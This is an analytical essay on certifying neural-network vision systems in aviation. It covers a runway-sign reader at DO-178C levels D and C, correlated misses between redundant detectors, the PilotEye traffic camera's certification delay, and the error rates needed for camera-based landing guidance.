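Suppose the network misses the same red sign in all three uses. With the flight bag, the pilot gets no alert but can still see the sign. With the safety monitor, the crew lose a protection when they may have overlooked the sign themselves. In the autonomous aircraft, nobody else is looking, so the aircraft may roll onto a runway in use. The same error leads to a worse failure condition each time, and the failure condition determines the assurance level.

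The added value rises in the same order, because it also depends on how much anyone relies on the output. A system that reads signs aloud adds little for a pilot who can see them. It adds much more if it stops the aircraft from entering an occupied runway, and taxiing without a pilot may be impossible without an onboard system that recognises signs.

The studies do not compare the network with a conventional alternative, such as checking the aircraft's satellite position against a stored map database of the airport. The team's image generator took the coordinates of every sign from such a database, which suggests that a map can already provide much of the same information. A camera adds most where the map is out of date or the position is unreliable, but nobody has measured how often it would prevent an accident in those cases.

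### Meeting the existing objectives at level D

The argument for level D depends on where the network sits among the documents that DO-178C requires. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, make four assumptions about the workflow:

- The analysis covers only the learned component. Conventional software around it follows DO-178C unchanged.
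- The network does not learn in service.
- A deep neural network stands in for learned components generally.
- System engineers train the network before software development begins, then hand it to the programmers as a finished design.

The approach depends most on the last assumption, under which the trained network takes the place of the low-level requirements. The written requirements from which the engineers built the network count as both the system requirements and the high-level requirements. The team borrowed this arrangement from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for projects in which engineers design a function as an executable model and derive code from it.

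This placement removes the worst difficulties at level D, because the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage apply only at level C and above. The remaining work is mostly testing against the written requirements.

DO-178C lets developers keep settings in separate parameter files, but one of its objectives, which applies even at level D, requires them to verify that each file is correct and complete. A network's weights seem to belong in such a file, but verifying them would mean checking all the behaviour they produce, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible. They avoid the objective by not using parameter files for the weights. I think this is the weakest step in their argument, because the weights are the same numbers wherever developers store them. An authority could reasonably ask why moving them into the code makes them need less checking.

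Thirteen of the 26 objectives at level D concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the authority. The analysis finds that ordinary methods satisfy these for a learned component at any level. It sets aside the objective on parameter files and, because all the software here is at level D, one on separating software of different levels. The case study addressed eight of the remaining 11 with its own requirements, reviews and tests. It left out the other three, which concern software architecture and running the program on the aircraft's computer, arguing that they are no different for a network.

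The team treated the training images as part of the high-level requirements, because the images define much of what the network will do. Colleagues therefore reviewed them for accuracy and consistency, as they would review a written requirement. The developers sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements they tested, so reviewers could confirm that every requirement had a test. Reviewers can work through a few hundred images this way, but with millions they could only check a sample.

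The data set was small. A script moved a virtual camera past signs at four American airports in the FlightGear flight simulator, producing about 30 labelled images a minute. The developers generated about 1,000 images and kept 500, using 55% for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for testing. They also took about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube and labelled them by hand. The network found more than 99% of the signs in the combined synthetic and real test images; the requirement was 95%.

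By the study's own account, its system-level numbers are arbitrary, so the 95% figure does not come from a safety assessment. The study calls its metric precision, but it is the number of correctly detected signs divided by the number of signs present, which most engineers would call recall. False alarms do not lower it. A separate set of difficult images tested for false alarms by including objects that carry text but are not signs. In that set, reporting nothing also counted as a pass when a real sign stood in poor light, which suits a product that reads signs aloud better than one that has to brake.

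If each test image holds one sign, a score above 99% on about 200 images means at most one miss, and the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 2.4%, which would meet the requirement. On the 50 real images alone, even a perfect score would give a bound of about 6%, which is not quite enough to establish the required 95%.

These bounds also assume that the test images did not influence the network's development, which was not entirely true. When the network fell short on the test set, the developers examined its failures, corrected labels, added training images and tested again until it passed. This is a sensible way to improve a network, but each round fits it a little more closely to the test set. A certification project would need a final set of images that nobody had used to guide such changes.

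Even so, the argument at level D is mostly convincing. DO-178C requires little evidence about the internal workings of any program at this level, so a network's opacity matters little, and more images would fix the weaknesses in the evidence. However, EASA's concept paper goes further than DO-178C by requiring stability of the trained model at level D, and the team still listed stability analysis as future work in its level C study. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, have since proposed automating part of the process for components of this kind.

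### What level C adds

At level C, the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage apply, and the placement that helped at level D becomes a problem. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel proposed combining an architectural change with extra verification in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (2022). Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues then applied the method to the safety-monitor use in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023).

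They added a second network and a runtime monitor that compares the two. ARP4754 lets a level C function rest on two independent members at level D, so each network needs only the level that the first study had already argued for. The team tried to make the two networks differ in every way it could control:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds signs in one pass, with 19 layers extracting features | Faster R-CNN, which proposes likely regions and then classifies them, with 50 layers extracting features |
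| Images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Developer | One person | Another person |

The requirements also call for the two networks to use different electronic hardware and for different people to verify each one. The team kept the image sets in separate repositories so that images could not leak between them. The second network achieved an average precision of 100% on its test images, though the study does not report the size of the X-Plane set.

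In service, the monitor compares the label and the box from each network. If they match, it passes on the first network's output; otherwise it blocks the output and marks the signal as invalid. The boxes match if their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.32. This is a loose test, since two boxes of equal size can pass when slightly less than half of each lies inside the other.

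The team chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time on the simulated test images. Disagreement may therefore block up to 5% of the outputs. At ten frames a second, 5% is one blocked frame every two seconds on average. Software could fill isolated gaps by combining several frames, but successive frames look alike, so the networks may disagree on many in a row.

The remaining additions concern data. The team used DVC, a tool for tracking versions of large files, to record which images each network used. It also wrote a program called DataTrace, which links each tagged image to the written requirements it represents. DataTrace uses these links to produce a matrix for reviewers to sample and a chart of how many images cover each condition.

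The chart shows whether the set contains enough fog or enough dusk, but combinations are harder to check. The data requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset, or 1,296 combinations. The first study's 500 images could cover fewer than half of them. The distances also stop at 16 metres, while the system requirements, carried over from the first study, specify recognition within 75 metres. An aircraft taxiing at 15 knots covers 16 metres in about two seconds, which leaves little time to warn the pilot, wait for a reaction and brake.

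For level C, the team analysed 23 further objectives from DO-178C and DO-331. By its own count, it met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network model instead of the final program, and justified five by the architecture. In the objective-by-objective table, however, only four are justified by the architecture. Those four are to identify requirements introduced by the network, trace the network to the written requirements, show that the tests cover what the network encodes, and achieve structural coverage. The fifth concerns how parts of the software pass data and control to each other, and the table assigns it to conventional methods that the team did not carry out in the study.

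Those four objectives lack evidence from inside a network, so the case for level C depends on whether the second network makes up for that gap.

### How often two networks miss the same sign

The monitor can only detect disagreement between the two networks. If both miss a sign, their empty outputs match and the monitor raises no alarm. If both mislabel a sign, their outputs must also match, because there are only two labels.

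Suppose each network misses a fraction p of signs. The chance that both miss the same sign is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at 1% and no correlation, both miss 0.01% of signs. If half of each network's misses coincide, both miss 0.5%, which is fifty times as many. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice in most tests, almost doubles the rate of shared misses.

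| Out of a million signs | Missed without warning | Blocked, with the signal marked invalid |
|---|---|---|
| One network alone | 10,000 | 0 |
| Two networks, independent misses | 100 | 19,800 |
| Two networks, half the misses shared | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Two networks, all misses shared | 10,000 | 0 |

The second network reduces silent misses by a factor of 100 in the best case, but only by a factor of two if it also misses half of the signs the first network misses. As a rough guide, the FAA's allowed probability falls by a factor of 100 between a minor failure condition and a major one, so a factor of two is a small gain for a second network, data set and team.

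The last column can be misleading because networks that share more misses disagree less often, which makes availability look better. A team that chooses its pair of networks for high availability may therefore choose networks that fail together.

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator and measured how often both detectors in each of the 21 pairs were wrong on the same object, counting missed objects and false detections as errors. The rate was 7.1% of objects in the best pair and 15.8% in the worst. Pairs from the same family of designs shared the most errors.

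Their figures can also be compared with what independent errors would produce. For YOLOv8n and RetinaNet, at least one detector was wrong on 23.9% of objects and both were wrong on 10.0%, so their error rates add up to 33.9% and average about 17%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on at most 2.9% of objects. The actual 10.0% is more than three times as high, and it means that about 59% of an average detector's errors coincide with the other's. The same calculation gives 36% for the pair with the least overlap and 77% for the pair with the most.

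It is therefore realistic to assume that half the misses coincide for detectors that differ in design. YOLOv8n and RetinaNet are also a fair match for the sign reader's pair, since YOLOv8n is a later YOLO and RetinaNet has the same kind of 50-layer feature extractor as the Faster R-CNN. But these were general-purpose detectors in simulated traffic, with error rates far above 1%. A network that misses only 1% has presumably learned the easy cases, and the remaining ones may well be hard for another good network too.

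Nagao and Machida varied the design of the detectors and the position of the cameras. The sign reader's networks also learned from different images, which is probably the most useful of the team's precautions. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that image classifiers of the same design trained on two very different data sets shared fewer errors than classifiers of two designs trained on the same data. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) had already found high agreement in errors between classifiers from different design families, all trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures.

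The FlightGear and X-Plane image sets follow the same list of airports, weather and distances, which limits how different they can be. A condition that the list omits, such as a sign half buried in snow, is likely to be missing from both. Conventional software has the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that identified ambiguities and omissions in a shared specification as an important source of faults common to multiple versions.

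The networks may also share their initial training. Developers with small data sets usually adapt a network already trained on a public image collection. If both networks started from the same collection, they would still have that training in common, even with separate simulators. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that performance is correlated among models that share a foundation but are trained on different data sets, particularly when those data sets are similar.

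Shared errors may also be most common in bad conditions, when the crew would most like help. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that combine text, images and other inputs. For each pair of models, it measured overlap as the number of examples both failed divided by the number at least one failed. The average overlap rose from 0.17 on clean inputs to 0.42 when text and images were strongly corrupted, and to 0.49 when three kinds of input were. Part of this rise is due to chance, because models that fail more often also fail together more often. The models answered questions rather than looking for signs, so the result does not predict how sign-reading networks will perform, but it is a reason to test pairs of them in fog and glare.

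More accurate networks may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models agreed more often when both were wrong. It is an open question whether sign detectors do the same, but a team should not assume that their errors will overlap less as accuracy improves.

The second network can still be useful. Earlier work cited in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* showed that several versions of a program can improve reliability in practice even when their faults are not independent. ARP4754 does not require a numerical proof of independence, so an authority could accept the design. But ARP4754's allowance comes from conventional systems, in which each member at level D is a program that people wrote and can read. The evidence on neural networks is a reason to ask for measurements before applying the allowance to them.

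The level C study reports that the overlap between the two networks' boxes follows a smooth statistical distribution, and treats this as consistent with the networks being dissimilar. But the overlap gives little information about signs that both networks missed, and the study does not report how often this happened.

Counting shared misses would be simple, because both networks can run on the same labelled images, but it would take many images. With 150 test images and no shared miss, the 95% upper bound on the shared rate is 2%, worse than the 1% assumed for a single network. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent signs without a shared miss, and showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000. A simulator could produce 30,000 images in under 17 hours at the study's image-generation rate, but they would share the simulator's errors. Real images need hand labelling, which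 the level D study already described as very expensive for a full test.

### Whether the design would pass in Europe

EASA's 2024 concept paper forbids lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned constituent, but the sign reader's level C design lowers both of its networks to level D. The two networks and their monitor support one function, so they seem to form a single constituent, and each network would have to stay at level C.

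On that reading, EASA could still accept the design, because it accepts supervised learning at level C in airborne systems. But each network would need the full level C evidence by itself, including generalisation bounds and a stability analysis of the training algorithm, which the study does not supply. Its analysis of the DO-178C objectives cannot replace that evidence, because for the hardest objectives it depends on the second network, which could no longer lower the requirements for the first. The monitor would still make the aircraft safer, but it would add to the assurance cost instead of reducing it.

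An applicant might argue that the two networks are separate constituents because they run on different hardware and come from different developers. This argument would help only if EASA's rule is limited to a single constituent.

The team left the autonomous use, at level B or A, for later. The present design would not suit that use, because blocking an output is safe only while a pilot can read the sign, and an autonomous aircraft would need some other way to determine its position. In *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024), Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues address a question that the sign studies left open. They assess the safety of a braking system that relies on a vision network, and their probability calculations allow for the network's low integrity and uneven performance. In a 2026 research report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues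 consider a system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. They base the safety case on the Overarching Properties instead of fitting a network into objectives written for code.

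## A camera system that warns pilots of traffic

PilotEye is a commercial product that uses a camera to detect other aircraft and shows them to the pilot. Daedalean, a Swiss company founded in 2016, developed its neural network. Avidyne, an American avionics maker, supplied most of the hardware and applied for approval in December 2021. Daedalean later prepared a helicopter version called Ailumina Vista. For both products, Daedalean targeted DAL C, the highest level at which EASA accepts a learned component.

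### What the camera adds

A pilot flying by sight has to see and avoid other aircraft. Most electronic aids depend on equipment in the other aircraft, such as a transponder, an ADS-B transmitter (which broadcasts the aircraft's position) or FLARM (a similar device common in gliders). A receiver can't show an aircraft that has none of these or has them switched off. Avidyne's *PilotEye A.I. Vision System* (2023) bases its sales case on this gap, and lists aircraft without ADS-B, drones and birds as things a camera can detect. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, gives the example of a glider with no transmitter descending through a light aircraft's path.

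Radar can also find aircraft that send no signal, and it works in darkness and cloud. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* describes a drone system with two configurations, only the larger of which carries radar. Weight and power may therefore favour a camera in a small aircraft. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri (2025) in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* that the company's whole system, including the camera, weighs 4.5 kg and uses 200 watts.

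The performance figures also come from the companies. David Hughes reports in a trade magazine that PilotEye can detect a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, at two miles and a 9 kg drone at a few hundred yards. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 100 knots each would close a two-mile gap in about half a minute. One aircraft at that speed would reach a drone hovering 300 yards ahead in about five seconds, which leaves the pilot little time to look, decide and turn. On these figures, the system is much more useful against other aircraft than against small drones.

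Hughes reports hundreds of hours of flight tests for PilotEye, and the makers claim more than 1,200 hours for Ailumina Vista. Even if the system had no failures in those 1,200 hours, that would only support a claim of less than one failure in 400 hours. The number of encounters would be more informative than the number of hours, because an hour in an empty sky tests only for false alerts. A useful claim would include how many aircraft came within range and how many the system missed.

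*Limitations of the See-and-Avoid Principle*, a 1991 report by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, provides independent evidence that warnings help. It reviews flight trials by John Andrews in which a traffic alert made a pilot's visual search about eight times as effective. A pilot who knows where to look can concentrate on a small patch of sky. Those alerts did not come from a camera, so the trials support the idea of a warning system but don't show that PilotEye is a good one.

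### Missed aircraft and false alerts

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the function in detail. It comes from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean that ended in May 2021, seven months before Avidyne's application.

In their design, a camera on the nose takes a 12-megapixel picture. Conventional software cuts it into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The network examines each tile, draws a box around anything it classifies as an aircraft or drone, and attaches a category and a confidence value. A conventional tracking program then links boxes from successive pictures into a track and estimates the time to collision. The pilot sees the track on a display, with a different symbol from transponder traffic and a small close-up of the object.

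The network needs at least 54 tiles to cover one picture, so at one picture a second it examines about 194,000 tiles an hour. Even if it made a false detection in only one tile out of 100,000, a single camera would produce about two false detections an hour. The tracker therefore waits for further detections before it shows anything to the pilot.

Tracking also helps with missed aircraft, but only if the misses are independent. Suppose the network misses an aircraft in 20% of pictures. If the misses are independent, it misses three pictures in a row 0.8% of the time. But if it misses because the aircraft is dark against a dark forest, the next picture will look much the same, and the chance of three misses in a row could approach 20%. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to look for operating conditions where errors cluster, since a good average can hide them.

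A false alert sends the pilot looking for an aircraft that isn't there and takes attention away from the rest of the sky. If a real threat appears every 50 hours and a false alert every five hours, ten out of eleven alerts are false, and pilots may start to ignore them. The enlarged picture helps because a pilot can dismiss a cloud at a glance. It doesn't help when the system misses an aircraft, which Cima and colleagues consider potentially the more serious error.

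### Why the advisory role matters

Cima and colleagues assessed the same detection function in two uses, advising a pilot and providing input to a flight control system that flies the aircraft by itself.

| Failure | Advising a pilot | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Function lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if another aircraft is a threat |
| Function lost without warning, no threat present | Major | Hazardous |
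| Function lost without warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output, recognised as wrong | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong output, not recognised | Major, or hazardous if another aircraft is a threat | Catastrophic |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from the pilot's ability to see traffic. This depends on the report's explicit assumption that pilots stay as alert to traffic as they would without the system.

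A simple model shows how much rests on that assumption. Let p be the chance that a pilot without the system misses a threatening aircraft, p′ the chance with the system installed, and s the chance that the system misses it. Suppose also that the pilot always avoids an aircraft after an alert. If the misses are independent, a threat goes unnoticed with probability

s × p′,

and the system helps as long as this is less than p. With invented figures of 40% for p, 60% for p′ (because the pilot looks out less) and 20% for s, the chance of an unnoticed threat falls from 40% to 12%. If the system misses only aircraft that the pilot also misses, the chance is 20%, which is still half the original. But if the system fails silently, s becomes 100% and the chance rises to 60%. The pilot would then be safer without it. A failure that comes with a warning is milder because the pilot knows to go back to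 looking out.

The table also raises a problem for the DAL C target. Two failures in the advisory column are hazardous, and for large aircraft a hazardous failure corresponds to DAL B, which EASA would refuse. EASA and Daedalean removed the assignment of levels from the public version of their report for confidentiality, so readers can only guess at their reasoning. The FAA's guidance for small aeroplanes, which the report cites, may allow lower levels than its guidance for airliners. The hazardous outcome also requires another aircraft on a collision course, and the applicant may have taken credit for how rarely that happens. An engineer planning a similar product should settle this point with the authority first.

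### The evidence planned for level C

Because the system only advises the pilot, it needs less assurance evidence, and other restrictions make that evidence easier to produce. The network's weights do not change in service, so the applicant has only one set to assure. The network processes one image at a time, and conventional software handles everything that depends on time. In the concept that EASA and Daedalean analysed, the system works only in good visibility, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, and switches off its output below 300 feet so that vehicles and aircraft on the ground do not set off alerts. It supplements the aircraft's existing traffic equipment.

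Cima and colleagues reject a runtime monitor as a general substitute for assuring the network, partly because, as AVSI described, a simple monitor is hard to build for a task like this. They add that even a perfect monitor would only detect the function's failures, not make it work more often. They conclude that the network, the tracker and the check on input pictures should together have a high assurance level, and that adding a simpler supervising system cannot lower it. In the runway-sign reader, by contrast, a second network lowered the assurance level of the first.

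The planned evidence follows a sequence that EASA and Daedalean call the W-shaped process:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component, then collect and label data to match them.
2. They choose the type of network and the training method, train candidates, and test the selected network on data kept out of training.
3. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not damaged its performance.
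4. Independently of the training team's work, reviewers verify that the data were complete and used correctly.

The central statistical claim in this process is a generalisation bound, which holds only if pictures in service come from the same distribution as those in the data set. The design therefore checks incoming pictures. The check can measure brightness, contrast and the amount of texture, over the whole picture and in small parts of it, and compare them with the ranges in the training data. It will catch a camera blinded by the sun but may accept a scene that is unusual in some other way, so the applicant also has to estimate how often an unfamiliar picture passes.

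Inspecting what the network responds to can reveal gaps in the data. One of Daedalean's networks mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a part shaped somewhat like a cone. A developer who finds such an error can add pictures of cones, but there is no list of all the other objects that might cause the same confusion.

If the tracker uses the network's confidence values, developers need separate evidence that those values are accurate. About 70% of the detections that the network assigns 70% confidence should be correct, for example. Cima and colleagues note that modern networks often fail this test, though developers can usually correct the values after training.

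All of this is in addition to ordinary avionics work. Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* lists DO-178C for the software, DO-254 for a custom chip, and the usual standards for system development and safety assessment. The company's engineers also planned hundreds of test scenarios with different intruders, positions and weather, using both real and simulated video. Daedalean says that moving from DAL C to DAL A would require more verification but no change in implementation, but nobody yet knows how to verify a network at DAL A.

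### From application to takeover

AIN (2021) reported the product's launch in July 2021. The stated plans already included landing guidance and possible support for autonomous flight. That December, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to existing aircraft. EASA was to validate the work at the same time.

Daedalean (2022) planned to launch PilotEye in 2023, and AIN's *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (2022) reported that certification was expected that year. By June 2025 the target had moved to the end of 2025, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, a promotional article. The regulators had by then completed two of their four audits. These normally cover planning, development, verification and the final review, in that order. The first two had taken three and a half years, so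 finishing the other two in six months was ambitious. In October 2025, AOPA reported that the third audit was to begin that summer and that no safety-critical AI system had yet received civil approval.

AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported in August that Destinus, a European drone maker, had agreed to buy Daedalean and would give priority to uncrewed aircraft. Destinus (2026) announced on 5 January that the purchase was complete. It promised to continue the civil work but moved Gouverneur to a post overseeing military programmes.

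It is unclear whether PilotEye is still heading for approval in autumn 2026. The January announcement calls Daedalean's technologies "certified" without naming a certificate, an aircraft or an authority. In a July press release about a military contest, Destinus described itself as a developer of strike missiles and interceptors, though the release had no reason to mention civil products. Neither release gives a new certification date or says the project has ended. Until an authority confirms an approval, other applicants should not treat PilotEye as a precedent.

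### What caused the delay, and what delay costs

The target slipped by at least two years between 2022 and 2025. Machine learning probably caused some of the delay. Avidyne's president, Dan Schwinn, told Aerospace Testing International that the system's novelty put the schedule at risk. When Avidyne applied, no regulator had an agreed means of compliance for a learned component. The joint report with EASA had left for later how to approve a retrained network and how much evidence each assurance level should require. EASA's second concept paper and the FAA's roadmap, which Gouverneur and AIN both present as regulatory progress, came more than two years after the application.

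Other work could have delayed a conventional product too. Daedalean's *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* says that the application covered a "comprehensive list of aircraft models", and every model raises questions about where to mount the camera and how to connect it. The applicant also had to qualify new hardware and satisfy two authorities at once. Meanwhile, Daedalean was preparing a helicopter version and changed its chief executive in September 2024. The companies announced the takeover after the schedule had slipped from 2023 to 2025, so it can't explain that delay, but it may have affected the schedule since then. The public record doesn't show how much of the delay each cause accounts for. I think machine learning accounts for a large share of the delay before 2025, because the applicant had to help work out the method while following it.

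Delay adds to the cost of assurance even when it involves no extra tests. Revenue arrives later, so it is worth less, and the company keeps paying the specialists it will need for the next audit. The invented device for 400 aircraft, introduced earlier, had a net gain of €3 million at DAL C, from €8 million of added value and €5 million of extra assurance. Suppose the same device is approved on the same evidence but two years late, and the company discounts future money at 10% a year. The added value falls to 8/1.1² = €6.6 million. Keeping eight engineers at €150,000 a year each over the two years costs another €2.1 million in present value. The gain of €3 million becomes a loss of about €0.5 million.

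A long wait also creates a technical problem. Daedalean kept flying in Europe and the United States to gather more data, which it says lets it improve the network. But an improved network needs new test results, so the applicant must either submit an older network or repeat part of the verification.

The companies say they invested heavily in certification staff and procedures for PilotEye, but they don't give a figure. Destinus valued its purchase of Daedalean at CHF 180 million, or about $225 million. That price covers the whole company, including its navigation, landing and military work, so it is a poor guide to what PilotEye cost or was worth.

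Gouverneur told Scerri that certification would let Daedalean approach more aircraft manufacturers, and that the company was already active in uncrewed and military markets that did not require certification. Those markets can bring in money for a small company during the years when a civil product cannot, but they can also draw engineers away from the civil product.

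## Camera-based landing guidance and the error rate it must reach

Before it sought approval for PilotEye, Daedalean worked with EASA on another camera system, which guides light aircraft to a runway. Before they pay for full assurance of this system, engineers can work out fairly cheaply what error rate its neural network must reach and whether anyone could prove that it does.

Two joint research projects studied the system, neither of them an application for approval. EASA published the report on the first, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), in March 2020. The report introduced the W-shaped process that the PilotEye plans later used. In the second, the FAA and Daedalean applied the process to a flying prototype, which Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*.

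### From a picture to a glide slope

The system's only external sensor is a forward-facing camera. One neural network finds the runways in view, and conventional software tracks them from one image to the next. The pilot selects a runway, or the system takes it from the flight plan. During the final descent, a second network uses the part of the image around that runway to estimate the runway's geometry, including the positions of its corners. Conventional software then uses this geometry to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway and smooths the result over time. The pilot sees how far the aircraft is above, below or to the side of the correct path, with an estimate of the uncertainty and a flag that marks each output as valid or invalid.

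EASA lists several functions that monitor this chain. They check the camera, the picture's characteristics and the computer's health, and can signal that the pilot should abandon the landing. If a picture differs too much from the training data, or the uncertainty is too high, the system switches its guidance off. The display also shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners marked, so the pilot can check their positions.

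### The gain over radio and satellite guidance

An instrument landing system (ILS) sends radio beams from antennas near the runway, and many small airfields don't have one. Satellite guidance needs less equipment on the ground, but it depends on precise runway coordinates and on a signal that can fail, be jammed or be faked. A camera doesn't need those coordinates or that signal, so Balduzzi and colleagues consider it as a backup for satellite navigation. Their claim that no available instrument can help general aviation pilots land is too strong, because many light aircraft carry ILS receivers.

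The system works only by day and in good visibility, when the pilot can see the runway too, so it cannot replace an ILS in cloud or fog, where an ILS is most valuable. Its benefit in normal use is helping pilots who misjudge an approach they can see. Balduzzi and colleagues cite figures showing that 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, and that more than 90% of accidents happen in good visibility. These figures suggest a large opportunity, but they don't show how many of these accidents better guidance would have prevented.

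Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén propose "Smart Eye", a landing aid for poor visibility, in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*. FAA rules revised in 2016 already let pilots, under certain conditions, descend to touchdown using images from infrared or other sensors instead of natural vision. Smart Eye would use neural networks to identify runway lights, surfaces and markings for the pilot. It could add more value than a daytime system, because aircraft could land in haze at airports with little ground equipment. But the pilot could not check its output by looking out of the window.

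The closest conventional alternative is vision software with hand-written rules. According to Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, a post about an Airbus project, such rules are too brittle outside controlled settings. Balduzzi and colleagues consider them far less accurate than neural networks. Both groups develop such networks, so a side-by-side test would be more convincing than their opinions.

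### What level the function carries

EASA classifies the system as AI Level 1A because it only gives the pilot information. EASA says the system can contribute to failure conditions as severe as hazardous. Connecting it to an autopilot could lead to more severe ones. A hazardous failure condition conflicts with EASA's own limit, as it did for PilotEye, and the example includes no DAL that would resolve the conflict.

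Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) assign DAL C to a similar system in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, an American company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. In their illustrative hazard assessment, failure to detect the runway is a major failure condition, with an allowed probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. Their aircraft also has satellite and inertial navigation and can use an ILS. Conventional software checks the camera-based position estimate against these sources. An aircraft with no other guidance would need a separate assessment, and probably a higher DAL.

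### From a safety target to a miss rate

A target such as 10⁻⁴ per approach needs to be converted into a limit on how often the network may be wrong about a single image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to do this. His example is the aircraft emergency braking system that Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues assessed, which uses a camera to detect "no entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. He considers only the warning to the crew, not the automatic braking.

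1. The crew should see the signs for themselves, so a faulty warning is a minor failure condition, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. The earlier assessment gives part of that allowance, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to the network's failure to confirm a sign. Pai halves it, on the assumption of two signs per flight and an average flight of four hours. The target becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
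3. The system has 12 pictures in which to find the sign. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot takes three seconds to react, and about 20 metres while it brakes. Detection must begin within 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. Twelve pictures fit into that time at about ten a second.
4. Conventional software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 pictures. Seven misses therefore prevent the warning.
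5. If the network misses the sign in each picture with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of no warning is

Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 pictures are misses. The sum equals the target when p is about 12.4%. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% to leave a margin. At 10%, the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. The earlier assessment had used a less exact formula and accepted a miss rate of 19% with five detections out of 12. Under Pai's formula, that combination fails about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of the time, twice the target.

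The result seems encouraging, because a network that misses one picture in ten is well within reach. Pai also calculates how many test pictures are needed to establish the miss rate. To have at most a one in 1,000 chance that the measured rate differs from the true one by more than 1.2 percentage points, half the distance between 10% and 12.4%, he needs 26,393 independent pictures. He notes that the formula he uses is pessimistic and that other methods might need fewer.

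Pai simplifies the problem by assuming that the camera works properly, the data arrive intact, and nothing in the scene resembles a "no entry" sign. He also considers only cases in which a sign is present, so false alarms do not count. He acknowledges that the requirements are therefore too optimistic. A designer could tolerate more misses by confirming a sign after four detections instead of six, but this would also cause more false alarms.

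The most serious assumption is that successive pictures are independent. Pai admits that they are not, but argues that engineers may still use the assumption to set requirements as long as they do not use it to verify them. That is reasonable only if they also test complete encounters with signs. A network could have a 10% miss rate because it misses every picture of one sign in ten. It would meet the requirement for single pictures but fail to warn the crew at 10% of signs, 500 times the target.

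Pai keeps the original target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ in his list of requirements, and testing against it would reveal such a network. By the 3/T calculation, showing directly that a network meets this target takes about 15,000 independent encounters without a failure. The 26,393 pictures must also be independent, so they would have to come from roughly as many encounters. Testing single pictures therefore does little to reduce the number of encounters needed to approve the network. It works much better as an early filter. A network that misses 30% of pictures in an ordinary test will not meet the target under this design, and developers can find that out with a few hundred pictures.

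### What a generalisation bound promises

Perhaps mathematics could reduce the amount of testing. Balduzzi and colleagues give the typical form of a generalisation bound:

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

- E_in is the network's average error on the training data.
- E_out is its expected error on all the pictures it could meet in service, weighted by how often each kind occurs.
- ε is the largest gap between the two that the bound allows.
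- δ is the chance that the training data were so unrepresentative that the bound does not hold.

With more data, developers can make ε or δ smaller. Reducing δ takes relatively little extra data because δ appears inside a logarithm. In Pai's calculation, reducing it from one in 1,000 to one in a billion would require less than three times as many pictures. Halving ε takes four times as many.

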